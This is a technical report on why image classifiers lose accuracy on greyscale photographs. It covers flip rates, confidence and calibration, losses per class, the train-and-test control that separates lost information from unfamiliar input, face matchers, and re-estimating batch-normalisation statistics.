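Singh and colleagues repeated the from-scratch training with three other designs, including BagNet-9, which classifies an image from patches nine pixels wide and ignores how they are arranged. The pattern across the datasets stayed similar, so they concluded that the task matters more than the architecture. The other measurements support this conclusion. Retained accuracy ranged from 0.18 to 0.91 for one design on six datasets, but only from 0.859 to 0.987 for the 12 networks that Burgert and colleagues tested on one set of photographs.

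Size explains at most some of the variation between networks. MobileNetV3, the smallest of the 12 with 5.4 million weights, had the lowest retained accuracy, but larger networks did not always retain more. The Swin transformer has 87.8 million weights and retained 0.941, while ConvNeXtV2 has 28.6 million and retained 0.969. These networks also differ in design, training recipe and in some cases training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

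The designs are also fairly old. ResNet-34 dates from 2015, although the measurement is from 2026, and the newest design in the comparison with people is from 2023. Their accuracy losses are a poor guide to how the strongest image models of 2025 and 2026 would do. CLIP's small drop suggests that broader training may help, but testing a model directly is much more reliable than extrapolating from these results.

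### How precise a measured drop is

A drop in accuracy measured on a few hundred photographs can be wrong by several percentage points. Geirhos and colleagues showed each person 640 colour and 640 greyscale photographs, which gives each person's drop a 95% margin of error of 3.4 to 3.8 points. Combining the three people narrows the margin to about 2.1 points, so their average drop of 1.88 points is compatible with a loss of between 0 and 4 points. The networks classified 4,480 photographs in each condition, and their individual margins are about one point.

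People cannot usefully classify the same photograph twice, because they may remember it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used different photographs for the colour and greyscale conditions, and did the same for the networks. An ordinary test of a classifier has no such restriction, and using the same photographs in both conditions gives a more precise result. If b of n images change from right to wrong and c change from wrong to right, then

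accuracy drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Suppose a model's accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 90% to 85% when the colour is removed, with 80 images changing from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The standard error of the drop is 1.04 points, so a 95% interval of two standard errors either side runs from roughly 3 to 7 points. If the colour and greyscale accuracies came from separate sets of 1,000 images, the interval would be about 2 to 8 points.

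These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Retraining the same network can also change the result, because the random starting weights and the order of the training images will differ. For the flower classifier, Singh and colleagues report a spread of 0.72 points in colour and 4.81 in greyscale, apparently the standard deviation over three training runs. Networks that are almost equally accurate in colour can thus differ considerably in greyscale, since training on colour images does little to determine how a network responds without colour. A developer comparing the greyscale accuracy of two training methods needs several runs of each, even if the colour scores hardly vary.

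## How individual predictions and their confidence change

The accuracy drop is a net figure. Photographs that a model gets right only in grey cancel out some of those it gets right only in colour, and photographs that move from one wrong class to another don't affect the figure. Two models with the same drop can therefore behave very differently on individual photographs. Their confidence can also differ, which matters when software accepts confident answers and sends the rest to a person.

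### How many predictions change

The flip rate is the share of photographs whose predicted class changes between the colour and grey versions. If b photographs go from right to wrong, c from wrong to right and d from one wrong class to another, then

flip rate = (b + c + d) / n.

In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, 80 became wrong and 30 became right, so accuracy dropped by 5 points. If another 25 changed from one wrong class to another, the flip rate would be 13.5%. The flip rate is always at least as large as the accuracy drop. A tester can compute it on any collection of colour photographs, without labels, because it only compares the model's predictions before and after the colour is removed.

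The closest large study tested altered colour in general, with greyscale as one setting among many. In *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2023) ran five networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They rotated the hue in steps of 10 degrees and, separately, varied the saturation from zero (greyscale) to twice the original. The table gives averages over all the settings, calculated from the published accuracies and shares of unchanged predictions.

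| Network | Hue: flip rate (%) | Hue: accuracy drop (points) | Saturation: flip rate (%) | Saturation: accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 6.1 |
| VGG-16 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 34.1 | 14.9 | 12.6 | 2.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The flip rate, the share of predictions that change, is at least twice the accuracy drop in every case. Across the saturation settings, ResNet-50 loses only half a percentage point of accuracy on average, but one prediction in twenty changes. Under hue rotation, about 115 of every 1,000 ResNet-50 predictions go from right to wrong, 25 go from wrong to right and 60 go from one wrong class to another. For AlexNet, 267 go from right to wrong, 32 from wrong to right and 269 from one wrong class to another, so almost half of its flips have no effect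 on its accuracy.

Mertens and colleagues plot the flip rates for fully grey images without printing the values, but they print the losses of accuracy. AlexNet lost 40.2% of its colour accuracy, a drop of about 23 points, and VGG-16 lost 18.8%, a drop of about 13 points. Their greyscale flip rates must therefore be at least about 23% and 13%. The saturation averages in the table are a poor substitute for the greyscale flip rates because they include many settings at which the colours look almost normal.

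When a colour change alters a model's prediction, the new class is often one that the model originally ranked below second. For ResNet-50, the new class had originally ranked an average of 5.5 places below the top when a saturation change altered the prediction, and 31.6 places below when hue rotation did. The standard deviations are 23 and 119 places, so a minority of changes to much lower-ranked classes must account for much of both averages.

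Mertens and colleagues conclude that larger networks are less sensitive and that the training data has little or no effect. Their own figures make both conclusions doubtful. Their ResNet-50 scored 80.3% on the original photographs. Burgert and colleagues list 80.4% for a ResNet-50 with modern training and 74.2% for a plainly trained one, so the stability of Mertens's network may come from its training recipe rather than its size. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of various artworks, had a flip rate of 36.8% under hue rotation, nearly twice that of the standard network. AlexNet was the only network for which the choice of training data made almost no difference.

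### How confidence changes

Modest changes in the class scores can flip a prediction. Suppose a model with three classes gives a colour photograph the scores 5, 2 and 1, and the first class is right. In grey the scores become 2.5, 2.8 and 1, so the model now predicts the second class.

| | Right class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: score | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Colour: probability | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
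| Grey: score | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Grey: probability | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

When the colour is removed, the model's confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.52, and its prediction changes from the right class to a wrong one. The probability of the right class falls further, from 0.94 to 0.39. A tester with labelled photographs should report both changes. Without labels, the tester can track the probability of the class that the model predicted in colour.

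A system that accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 will accept the colour prediction and send the incorrect grey one to a person. It would also reject a correct answer if the grey scores were 2.8, 2.5 and 1, because the right class would have a probability of only 0.52. If the grey scores were 2, 5 and 1, it would accept the wrong answer, because the wrong class would have a probability of 0.94. This could happen when a grey object closely resembles a typical member of another class.

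A confidence threshold can also miss a general weakening of the model's response. If greyscale conversion lowers the scores from 5, 2 and 1 to 3, 0 and −1, the confidence stays at 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

### Whether the confidence is still justified

Lower confidence in grey is appropriate if the model is also right less often. Calibration error measures how well the two agree. The usual calculation sorts the predictions into bands of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

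calibration error = sum over bands of (share of predictions in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tester runs 1,000 photographs through a model in both versions and uses two bands, divided at 0.8.

| | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, 0.8 or above | 800 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Colour, below 0.8 | 200 | 0.60 | 60% |
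| Grey, 0.8 or above | 500 | 0.95 | 85% |
| Grey, below 0.8 | 500 | 0.60 | 45% |

The calibration error is zero in colour and 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125 in grey. Accuracy falls by 23 points, from 88% to 65%, but average confidence falls by only 10.5 points, from 0.88 to 0.775, so the model is overconfident on grey images.

A confidence threshold of 0.8 that worked well in colour lets through a larger share of errors in greyscale, where 15% of the accepted answers are wrong instead of 5%. The system also accepts fewer answers in greyscale. It sends 500 photographs to a person, although the model had classified 225 of them correctly. A developer who expects greyscale input should therefore use greyscale photographs to set the threshold.

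Calibration error measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so an underconfident model can score as badly on greyscale images as an overconfident one. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence gives a positive number if the model is overconfident overall and a negative number if it is underconfident. Tests often group predictions into ten or fifteen confidence bands, and each band needs enough photographs because chance variation in a sparsely filled band looks like miscalibration.

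A search found no published calibration errors for greyscale photographs. The closest evidence comes from Burgert and colleagues' scores on the 16 everyday categories with and without the 0.5 threshold. The difference between the two scores is the share of photographs that a network classifies correctly but with at most half of the probability on the right category. This share rises from 0.8% in colour to 2.7% in grey for the plain ResNet-50, from 0.9% to 2.5% for the modern one, and from 0.4% to 1.8% for ConvNeXtV2.

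Low-confidence correct answers thus became roughly three to five times as common, though they remained rare. The shares are probably higher for ordinary photographs, because Burgert and colleagues chose most of theirs from those the networks classified with high confidence in colour. Whether the networks were overconfident in grey cannot be determined from these figures, because that also depends on how confident they were in their wrong answers.

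### Flips as a warning sign

Predictions that change with the colours are more likely to have been wrong originally. In the hue experiment, about 43% of the ResNet-50 predictions that flipped had been wrong on the original photograph, compared with 14% of those that stayed the same. For AlexNet, the figures are 53% and 31%. Mertens and colleagues call the reason unclear. A likely explanation is that correct predictions tend to have a larger lead over the next class, so a given change in the scores is less likely to overturn them.

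One check that does not rely on the model's confidence is to show it several colourings of the same picture and distrust answers that vary. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) tries this with models that answer questions about biomedical images. It compares the model's answer on the grey image with its answers on five artificially coloured versions, and ranks the answers by how much they disagree. Some disagreement would arise from randomness alone, so a second ranking uses six runs on the same grey image. The test also includes the model's stated confidence, which takes one run instead of six. An ordinary classifier gives the same output every time it sees the same image, so repeated runs would add nothing and any disagreement between colourings must come from the colours.

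### Which classes lose the most

Averages over a whole test set also hide large differences between classes. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) converted the ImageNet validation photographs to greyscale, classified them with GoogLeNet and compared the results for groups of related classes. The largest changes were in food, with −67% for dishes, −60% for fruits and −43% for vegetables. Results for electronic equipment and seats did not change, while those for measuring instruments fell by 1% and those for wheeled vehicles and structures fell by 3% each.

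This mostly fits the distinction between colour-diagnostic classes and the rest, but some man-made objects lost a lot. Lifeboats lost 84%, tennis balls 58%, jack-o'-lanterns 48% and lipsticks 42%. Alsallakh and colleagues inspected the training photographs and found that each of these classes had a particular colour, whereas colours varied widely within the stable groups. Evidently, a distinctive shape did not prevent these losses if the network could learn an easier cue.

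Alsallakh and colleagues describe the group percentages as changes in accuracy, but the accompanying diagram shows precision, so it is less certain what the percentages measure. Precision is the share of the photographs assigned to a group that belong there, while recall is the share of a group's own photographs that the network assigns to it. Suppose a network assigns 90 of 100 fruit photographs to the fruit group, along with 10 pictures of other things. If it assigns only 36 fruit photographs and 4 others when the colour is removed, precision stays at 90% while recall falls from 90% to 36%. The reported confusions concern recall, because GoogLeNet mistook grey food for tableware, cookware, containers, fungi and fishes. The ranking of the groups is probably sound, but the percentages are not directly comparable with the accuracy drops in other experiments.

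The effect of removing colour also varies between photographs of the same class. Alsallakh and colleagues found that GoogLeNet recognises strawberries partly through a unit that responds to red objects. Neither grey strawberries nor unripe ones in full colour activated this unit, and the network often misclassified both. A test set with many unripe strawberries would therefore show lower accuracy in colour and a smaller drop when the colour is removed.

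Even when errors are concentrated in certain classes, a network's predictions can still be spread across many categories. Geirhos and colleagues checked how evenly their three networks used the 16 categories and found that predictions remained well spread in greyscale. If a model gives most greyscale photographs the same few labels, the tester should first suspect a preprocessing fault.

In a newer analysis, Burgert and colleagues calculated retained accuracy for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes after removing colour, smoothing away texture or shuffling small patches of the image to disrupt local shape. Losing local shape reduced accuracy more than losing colour did in 94.2% of the classes, and losing texture did so in 77.6%. Colour was therefore the least important of the three cues for most classes, but it mattered at least as much as texture in more than a fifth of them.

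The classes they list as unusually dependent on colour are sunglass, tank suit, ladle, coffeepot, chain and tam-tam (a kind of gong), not the fruits one might expect. Overlapping labels may explain some of them. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which Alsallakh and colleagues list as duplicates, and two classes for one-piece swimsuits. A small change in the scores could move many photographs from one label to the overlapping one, so the class would seem to depend heavily on colour even though the network still recognised the object. Each class also has only 50 validation photographs, so some of the most extreme results among the 1,000 classes will be due to chance. A tester should check which labels replaced the right one before calling a class colour-dependent.

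*Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) describes a network that guesses plausible colours for a grey photograph, and compares how well a VGG classifier did on 48,000 grey ImageNet photographs and on their recoloured versions. The classifier did better on some classes after recolouring but worse on others, presumably where the guessed colours were wrong or misleading.

### Contrast between object and background

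Colour can also help a model by separating an object from its surroundings, whatever the object's typical colour. For *ColorSense*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2022) had people label the main colour of the object and of the background in all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They classed photographs as "hard" if the two colours were the same, "easy" if they contrasted strongly, and "medium" otherwise.

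Every type of network tested was more accurate on the easy photographs than on the hard ones. The average gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 2.2 points for ConvNeXt to 3.1 points for ResNets. Larger models did not have clearly smaller gaps, and more elaborate training narrowed the gap by only about half a point.

When Chiu and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale, the accuracy gap between the easy and hard groups shrank but did not disappear. The easy photographs lost more accuracy than the hard ones, as one would expect if colour had been separating the object from its background. The way they defined the groups plausibly explains the remaining gap. The easy group had to meet a standard for readable text on web pages, which compares the luminance of two colours. Its objects therefore tend to differ from their backgrounds in brightness as well as hue, and greyscale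 conversion preserves most of the difference in brightness.

Chiu and colleagues tried to control for brightness by repeating the test on colour photographs with similar average luma. ResNet-50 still scored lower on the hard group (73.6%) than on the easy one (77.9%). But this control doesn't account for contrast between object and background, since a dark car on a pale road can have the same average luma as a mid-grey car on a mid-grey road.

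The gap was larger for land vehicles, at 6.6 points for ResNets and 6.9 for vision transformers. This is compatible with GoogLeNet's loss of only 3% on wheeled vehicles. Cars come in many colours, so a network cannot identify them by a typical colour, but it may still fail to pick out a white van against snow. The vehicle figures come from fewer photographs, and chance variation tends to widen the difference between the best and worst of three groups. The difference between vehicles and all classes was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

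## Separating lost information from unfamiliar input

Training on greyscale images can help a colour-trained model if it loses accuracy because grey input is unfamiliar, but it cannot restore a distinction that was lost with the colour.

### The train-and-test control

The test requires two models of the same design, one trained on colour photographs and the other on greyscale versions of the same photographs. Running both models on both versions of the test set gives four accuracies, shown here with invented numbers.

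| | Tested in colour | Tested in greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-trained model | 80% | 62% |
| Greyscale-trained model | 74% | 75% |

The colour-trained model's accuracy falls 18 points, from 80% on colour images to 62% on grey ones. The greyscale-trained model gets 75% of the same grey images right, so they contain enough information for a network of this design to reach 75%. The information loss is the 5 points between 80% and 75%, and the shift loss is the 13 points between 75% and 62%.

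Let CC be the accuracy of the colour-trained model in colour, CG its accuracy in greyscale, and GG the accuracy of the greyscale-trained model in greyscale. Adding and subtracting GG splits the drop in two:

CC − CG = (CC − GG) + (GG − CG)

accuracy drop = information loss + shift loss.

The equation always holds, because GG cancels out, but how well its two terms measure information loss and shift loss depends on how the tester trained the models. If the greyscale-trained model had too little training, GG understates how much information the grey images contain, and some of the shift loss is counted as information loss. The tester therefore needs to give both models comparable training on the same photographs, and to use the same greyscale conversion for the training and test images.

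Even a careful split between lost information and unfamiliar input applies only to one network design and one training set. If a network has too few training photographs to learn the shapes that separate two classes in grey, the resulting errors count as information loss under the control, although more photographs would reduce them.

Information loss can be negative. Suppose most training photographs of one class have a blue background and the test photographs do not. The colour-trained model may learn to rely on the blue background and do worse in colour than the greyscale-trained model does in grey. CC − GG is therefore the benefit of colour to a particular model minus any harm from misleading colours.

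Training a second model from scratch can take a lot of compute, but a smaller experiment can put an upper bound on the information loss. If any model of the same design scores X on the grey images, they contain enough information for that score, so the loss is at most CC − X. One way to get such a score is to briefly train the colour model further on grey images.

### How much of ImageNet survives in grey

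Xie and Richmond (2018) measured information loss on ImageNet directly in a medical imaging paper, *Pre-training on Grayscale ImageNet Improves Medical Image Classification*. They trained an Inception-V3 network from scratch on 1.28 million colour photographs, then trained a one-channel version on the same photographs converted to luma. The colour model correctly classified 73.72% of the 50,000 colour validation photographs, and the greyscale model 73.23% of their greyscale versions.

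The information loss is therefore 0.49 points. Each model was trained only once, so a difference this small is compatible with no loss or with a loss of about one point. Two details may have made colour look less useful than it is. Inception-V3 can reach 78.0% on these photographs, so the colour model may not have learned all it could from colour. Training also randomly altered the intensities of the colour channels, which made exact colours a less reliable cue.

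A small average loss can include large losses in a few classes. The 0.49 points amount to a net loss of 245 photographs, and each class has 50, so ten classes that each lost about half of their photographs could account for the whole drop. Xie and Richmond found that the colour model did better on ice cream and mink, and that the greyscale model mistook some ice cream for chocolate sauce. The greyscale model did better on printers and piers, and the colour model had labelled many of the piers as suspension bridges.

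Xie and Richmond conclude that colour is not a critical feature for classifying natural images. Their experiment supports this for networks trained only on greyscale images. They did not test the colour-trained model on grey photographs, so the result does not show how much a network trained on colour images depends on colour.

Kihara and colleagues provide numbers for the shift loss. Their colour-trained ResNet-34 fell from 73.90% to 62.45% in greyscale. They also trained a ResNet-34 on greyscale ImageNet, but used it only to teach another network, and their tables list the accuracy of the network it taught. That network, which learned from colour photographs as well, scored 69.51% in greyscale. This gives a bound:

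information loss ≤ 73.90 − 69.51 = 4.39 points

shift loss ≥ 69.51 − 62.45 = 7.06 points.

Shift loss would then account for at least 62% of the 11.45-point drop. This bound is slightly too high, because learning from another network can raise accuracy regardless of colour. A ResNet-34 taught by an ordinary colour model scored 74.72% in colour and 62.97% in greyscale. If that network is used as the colour model, the information loss is at most 5.21 points and the shift loss is at least 6.54 points, or 56% of the network's 11.75-point drop.

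Both calculations attribute more than half of the drop to unfamiliar input. This suggests that greyscale photographs still contain the information needed to recover most of the accuracy that ImageNet classifiers lose on them. If ResNet-34 loses as little information as Inception-V3 did, unfamiliar input accounts for about 11 of the 11.45 points. This is only a rough upper estimate, because the two networks differ in design and training.

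### Other versions of the control

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran the control on the 16 everyday categories by training a ResNet-50 from scratch on one kind of image at a time, including colour and greyscale. They then tested each network on every kind. Each network outperformed human observers on the kind of image it had trained on. People recognise these categories almost as well in greyscale as in colour, so greyscale images must keep most of the information needed for such broad labels.

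Their results for random noise show that shift loss can be large. A network trained on one kind of noise classified more than 70% of images with that noise correctly, while networks trained on many other distortions but not that one scored 11 to 14%, so shift loss accounted for more than 55 percentage points. Greyscale is a mild shift by comparison for a network trained on ImageNet.

In *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025) studied whether infants benefit from the poor colour vision of their first months. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet in colour only, in greyscale only, or in one and then the other. Networks trained only on greyscale images generalised well to colour ones, but networks trained only on blurred images did poorly on sharp ones.

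The first layer helps explain why greyscale-trained networks work on colour images. During greyscale training, the three input channels are identical, so each training step changes a filter's red, green and blue weights by the same amount. The three weights end up equal, apart from differences left over from their random starting values. Given a colour photograph, such a filter responds to the plain average of the channels, which is itself a greyscale conversion. A greyscale-trained model's high score on colour images therefore mainly shows that the model ignores colour, and is not evidence that a colour-trained model would do equally well in grey.

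### An error rate that fits both explanations

A reported loss is hard to interpret if it is unclear which models the researchers trained. Funt and Zhu (2018), in *Does Colour Really Matter?*, tested ResNet-50 on full-colour images, greyscale images and dichromatic ones, which imitate vision with two types of colour receptor instead of three. They report that the error rate rose by "only 12%" in greyscale. Their abstract contrasts a "full-colour classifier" with a "grayscale classifier", which suggests but does not confirm that they trained a separate network for greyscale. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the 12% is relative or in percentage points.

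The two uncertainties are connected. A plainly trained ResNet-50 gets about 26% of ImageNet photographs wrong. If Funt and Zhu's network had a similar error rate, a relative increase of 12% would raise it to 29%. That rise of about 3 points would be plausible for a retrained network that had lost only the information in colour. An increase of 12 percentage points would raise the error rate to 38%, close to the result for the ResNet-34 with no greyscale training. Retraining and a relative increase seem more likely, given the wording and the conclusion that colour is "far from crucial", but both points should be checked before the figure is quoted as a measure of either kind of loss.

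Funt and Zhu also looked at photographs that only the full-colour classifier got right. The object's own colour was crucial in some, but they suggest that colour may matter even more for working out which object is in front and separating it from the background. This fits Chiu and colleagues' finding that photographs with strong colour contrast between object and background lost the most accuracy in greyscale.

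### Transfer to chest X-rays

X-rays contain no colour, so they offer another way to study the effect of unfamiliar input. Xie and Richmond trained each of their two ImageNet models further on 70% of a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 lung diseases. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with the disease above one without it, and is 0.5 for guessing.

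The average AUC was 0.750 for the model pretrained on colour ImageNet and 0.771 for the model pretrained on greyscale ImageNet. The greyscale-pretrained model did better on all 14 diseases, and significantly so on eight. The largest gain was for emphysema, from 0.790 to 0.839. On a smaller collection of 3,691 X-rays, accuracy at telling normal from abnormal images rose only from 72.25% to 72.62%, which was not statistically significant.

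Xie and Richmond suggest that pre-training on greyscale gives a network more features that are useful for grey images. That is plausible, since some filters in a network trained in colour respond to colour differences, which X-rays don't contain. However, the greyscale model trained on the larger X-ray collection for about 250,000 steps before its performance levelled off, compared with 85,000 for the colour model, so some of the gain could come from the longer training. The advantage applies only to images that are grey to begin with, not to images of skin or stained tissue, where the diagnosis can depend on colour.

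### Why face recognition hardly suffers

Face recognition is the clearest case in which colour-trained models do not fail in greyscale. A face matcher turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it treats the photographs as showing the same person.

In *What's color got to do with it?*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) ran two colour-trained face matchers, one of them a commercial product, on pairs of faces in colour and on the same pairs in greyscale. The photographs came from a set of 127,317 covering four demographic groups. The colour and greyscale similarity scores had a correlation of about 0.97 for one matcher and 0.96 for the other, and removing colour did not consistently raise or lower the scores in any group. A matcher that lost much accuracy because greyscale input was unfamiliar would not produce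 such similar scores, although correlation does not measure accuracy, and some pairs near the threshold could still switch between match and non-match.

They also trained new matchers on colour and on greyscale images. The table shows the average accuracy over five standard benchmarks for matchers trained with ArcFace, a common method for training face matchers.

| Network | Colour-trained, tested in colour (%) | Greyscale-trained, tested in colour (%) | Greyscale-trained, tested in greyscale (%) |
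|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.38 | 96.13 | 96.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.28 | 97.19 | 97.34 |
| ResNet-101 | 97.45 | 97.48 | 97.44 |

The information loss is 0.14 points for ResNet-18, −0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.01 for ResNet-101. *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia* (2023), the shorter study that this one extends, also found no consistent gain from colour. Achromatopsia is complete colour blindness.

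**Depth.** ResNet-18, the shallowest of the three networks, was the only one for which greyscale training clearly reduced accuracy. The reduction was small because all the scores were near 100%, but the greyscale-trained ResNet-18 made about 7% more errors on colour test images than the colour-trained one. Bhatta and colleagues suggest that shallow networks cannot represent complex facial features and so depend more on simple ones such as colour. The deeper networks also have more weights, so the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of size. Greater depth also did not always close the gap. With another training method, AdaFace, the greyscale-trained ResNet-101 was still slightly but significantly worse than the colour-trained one on two harder benchmarks of colour images.

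**Grey photographs in the training data.** Bhatta and colleagues checked three popular training sets of faces from the web and found that 6 to 8% of the images were grey, and that 34 to 60% of the people had at least one grey photograph. A network that must assign a person's grey and colour photographs to the same identity might learn to ignore colour. To test this, they removed every grey image from one set and ran the comparison in the table on the remaining 3.9 million photographs, in colour or converted to greyscale. Colour still gave the deep networks no advantage.

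This experiment shows that grey training images do not explain why colour adds so little information about identity, but they may still help a colour-trained matcher cope with grey faces. The publicly available matcher in the similarity test was trained on a set in which 43% of the people had a grey photograph, and the commercial product's training data are unknown. Training a matcher on the cleaned set and then testing it on grey faces would show whether grey training images help.

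Including a few grey images in the training set does not seem to be enough on its own to make a classifier robust to greyscale. A supplementary note to *Inferring topological transitions in pattern-forming processes with self-supervised learning* (2022), a physics paper that uses an ImageNet network, puts the share of monochrome images in ImageNet's training set at about 2%. That is an average of about 26 images per class, yet ImageNet classifiers still lose many points of accuracy in greyscale.

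A better explanation is that colour does little to identify people in web photographs. Bhatta and colleagues took ten photographs of each of 200 people and averaged the colour of the skin above the upper lip. For each photograph, they checked whether the one with the closest average showed the same person. With only a few people in the comparison, the closest match was correct more often than chance, but this advantage almost vanished as they added more people. Lighting and cameras vary so much that one face appears in many colours. Bhatta and colleagues accept that colour could be more useful in a system that photographs everyone under the same lighting.

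The trained weights fit this explanation. In the first layer of a colour-trained ResNet-50, about a third of the 64 filters had weights close to zero, and most of the others had similar weights for red, green and blue. Such filters discard most of the colour, so their output barely changes when it is removed beforehand. When Bhatta and colleagues allowed the first layer only one filter, the network learned something close to the standard greyscale conversion and still averaged 97.25%.

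### Where the split would come out differently

The face results and the ImageNet results have different causes. In both cases, colour adds little information that a network cannot get elsewhere. But colours vary widely between photographs of the same face, while many ImageNet classes have a typical colour that is easy to learn. An ImageNet classifier therefore learns to use colour, even though it could be almost as accurate without it, and incurs a shift loss when the colour is removed.

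Removing colour should lose more information in very small pictures, such as those in the CIFAR collections. *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (2026) compared colour and greyscale input on these collections and found that colour helped both ResNets and a simple network without filters. Tests of colour-trained models alone suggest that the effect of removing colour also depends on the task. According to *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology*, Buhrmester and colleagues found that switching to greyscale raised the error rate by about 8% on CIFAR-10. The switch had a larger effect on CIFAR-100 and on landscapes, but little effect on finding people in a scene. Without a greyscale-trained model for each task, the effect of lost information cannot be separated from that of unfamiliar input.

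The colour-trained networks that Singh and colleagues tested on birds and flowers lost a lot of accuracy in greyscale, but measuring how much of that loss comes from missing information would require a greyscale-trained network for each dataset. The colours of plumage and petals probably carry information that outlines lack, so the information loss should be well above the half a point on ImageNet.

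## Finding where the network uses colour

ImageNet classifiers lose accuracy on greyscale images, and more than half of that loss seems to occur because the input is unfamiliar. The objects are still recognisable, so some part of the network must stop working properly. The first layer is the natural place to start looking, because only its filters multiply the red, green and blue values directly.

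### What a filter receives from a grey patch

The red-minus-green filter, with weights 1, −1 and 0, gives about 2.8 on the normalised red berry pixel and about −1.6 on the green leaf pixel, so its output changes by 4.4 at the border between berry and leaf. In greyscale both pixels become grey 81, and the filter gives about −0.11 on both sides of the border. Other greys give similar results, from −0.08 for black to −0.18 for white, while colour pixels can give anything from −4.5 to 4.3.

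A filter's response to a grey pixel depends only on the sum of its red, green and blue weights. A colour-opponent filter's weights cancel, so it loses nearly all of its response when the colour is removed. Many filters have weights that only partly cancel. For example, a filter with weights 1, −0.5 and 0 still responds to grey edges, at half the strength of a filter with weights 1, 0 and 0.

These filters emerge in training. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, found both single-opponent and double-opponent units, which are also known from animal vision. A single-opponent unit compares two colours in one area, so it can signal that a region is red. A double-opponent unit also compares neighbouring areas, so it responds to a border between red and green. Converting an image to greyscale removes the colour differences that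 both types detect.

### Statistics recorded on colour images

In ResNets and many other networks, a step called batch normalisation follows each layer of filters. It rescales every channel x as

output = γ × (x − mean) / spread + β,

where the spread is the standard deviation and the network learns γ and β. During training, the mean and spread come from the current batch of images. The network also keeps a running average of both and uses it at test time, which, as Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, makes each prediction independent of the other images in the batch. In a colour-trained model, these stored values describe colour photographs, and they stay the same when the input turns grey.

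If the red-minus-green channel has a stored mean of −0.1 and a spread of 0.8, with γ = 1 and β = 0, the berry comes out at 3.6 and the leaf at −1.9. Every grey falls between −0.10 and 0.02, so the channel is nearly constant across the greyscale picture.

The damage can grow in later layers, which combine colour channels with brightness channels. For example, a second-layer unit's total might average 3 on colour photographs, with a standard deviation of 2. Without the colour contribution, it might average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Batch normalisation still subtracts 3 and divides by 2, so the average output is now −1. Most networks then set negative values to zero. If the totals follow a bell curve, the unit was active at half of all positions in colour but is active at only about 2% in greyscale. A unit that helps to detect a chair leg could therefore output zero even when the leg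 is clearly visible, because colour normally contributes to its total.

### Re-estimating the statistics

This explanation suggests repairing the network by measuring the means and spreads again on grey images. In the example, the second-layer unit would then have an average of 0 and a spread of 1 again, and would be active half of the time. The repair needs no labels and does not change the filter weights. *Batch Normalization*, the 2015 paper that introduced the technique, listed this kind of adaptation as future work, and *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) turned it into a method.

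The gains on other kinds of altered image are large. Benz and colleagues used 32 unlabelled images for each type and severity of corruption in ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet test photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar faults. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7% for a ResNet-50, and from 58.1% to 63.3% for one trained to resist corruption. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) reports improvements for all 25 designs tested. ImageNet-C has no greyscale condition, and there seems to be no published measurement of the gain on greyscale photographs.

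The gain may well be smaller in greyscale, because re-estimating the first layer's statistics would amplify a meaningless signal. The red-minus-green filter's output on grey images varies by only 0.1 between black and white. If the greys in the photographs have a spread of a quarter of the full range, the filter's output has a spread of about 0.024. Dividing by this number raises the output to full strength, about 2 for black and −2 for white. Later layers learned to treat positive values in this channel as red and negative ones as green, so they would now treat shadows as red and highlights as green. Keeping the stored statistics in the first layer and re-estimating the rest should avoid the problem, and trying both versions takes only minutes.

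The estimates also need enough images. At the usual input size, 32 images give a ResNet about 400,000 values per channel in the first layer but only 1,568 in the last, where each channel is a 7 by 7 grid. *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) reports that the gain grew with batch size and that very small batches could lower accuracy. One compromise is to blend the stored and new statistics, for instance by giving the stored values the same weight as 32 new images. By default, PyTorch replaces a tenth of each stored value with every batch, so about 35% of the colour statistics remain after ten batches unless the tester resets the stored values first.

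Re-estimation can make results worse even with enough images. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports an overall benefit from it for classifiers. But in *Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures* (2026), on tracing blood vessels and roads, the overlap between predicted and true roads fell from 61.40 to 50.15 out of 100 when the model used only the new statistics.

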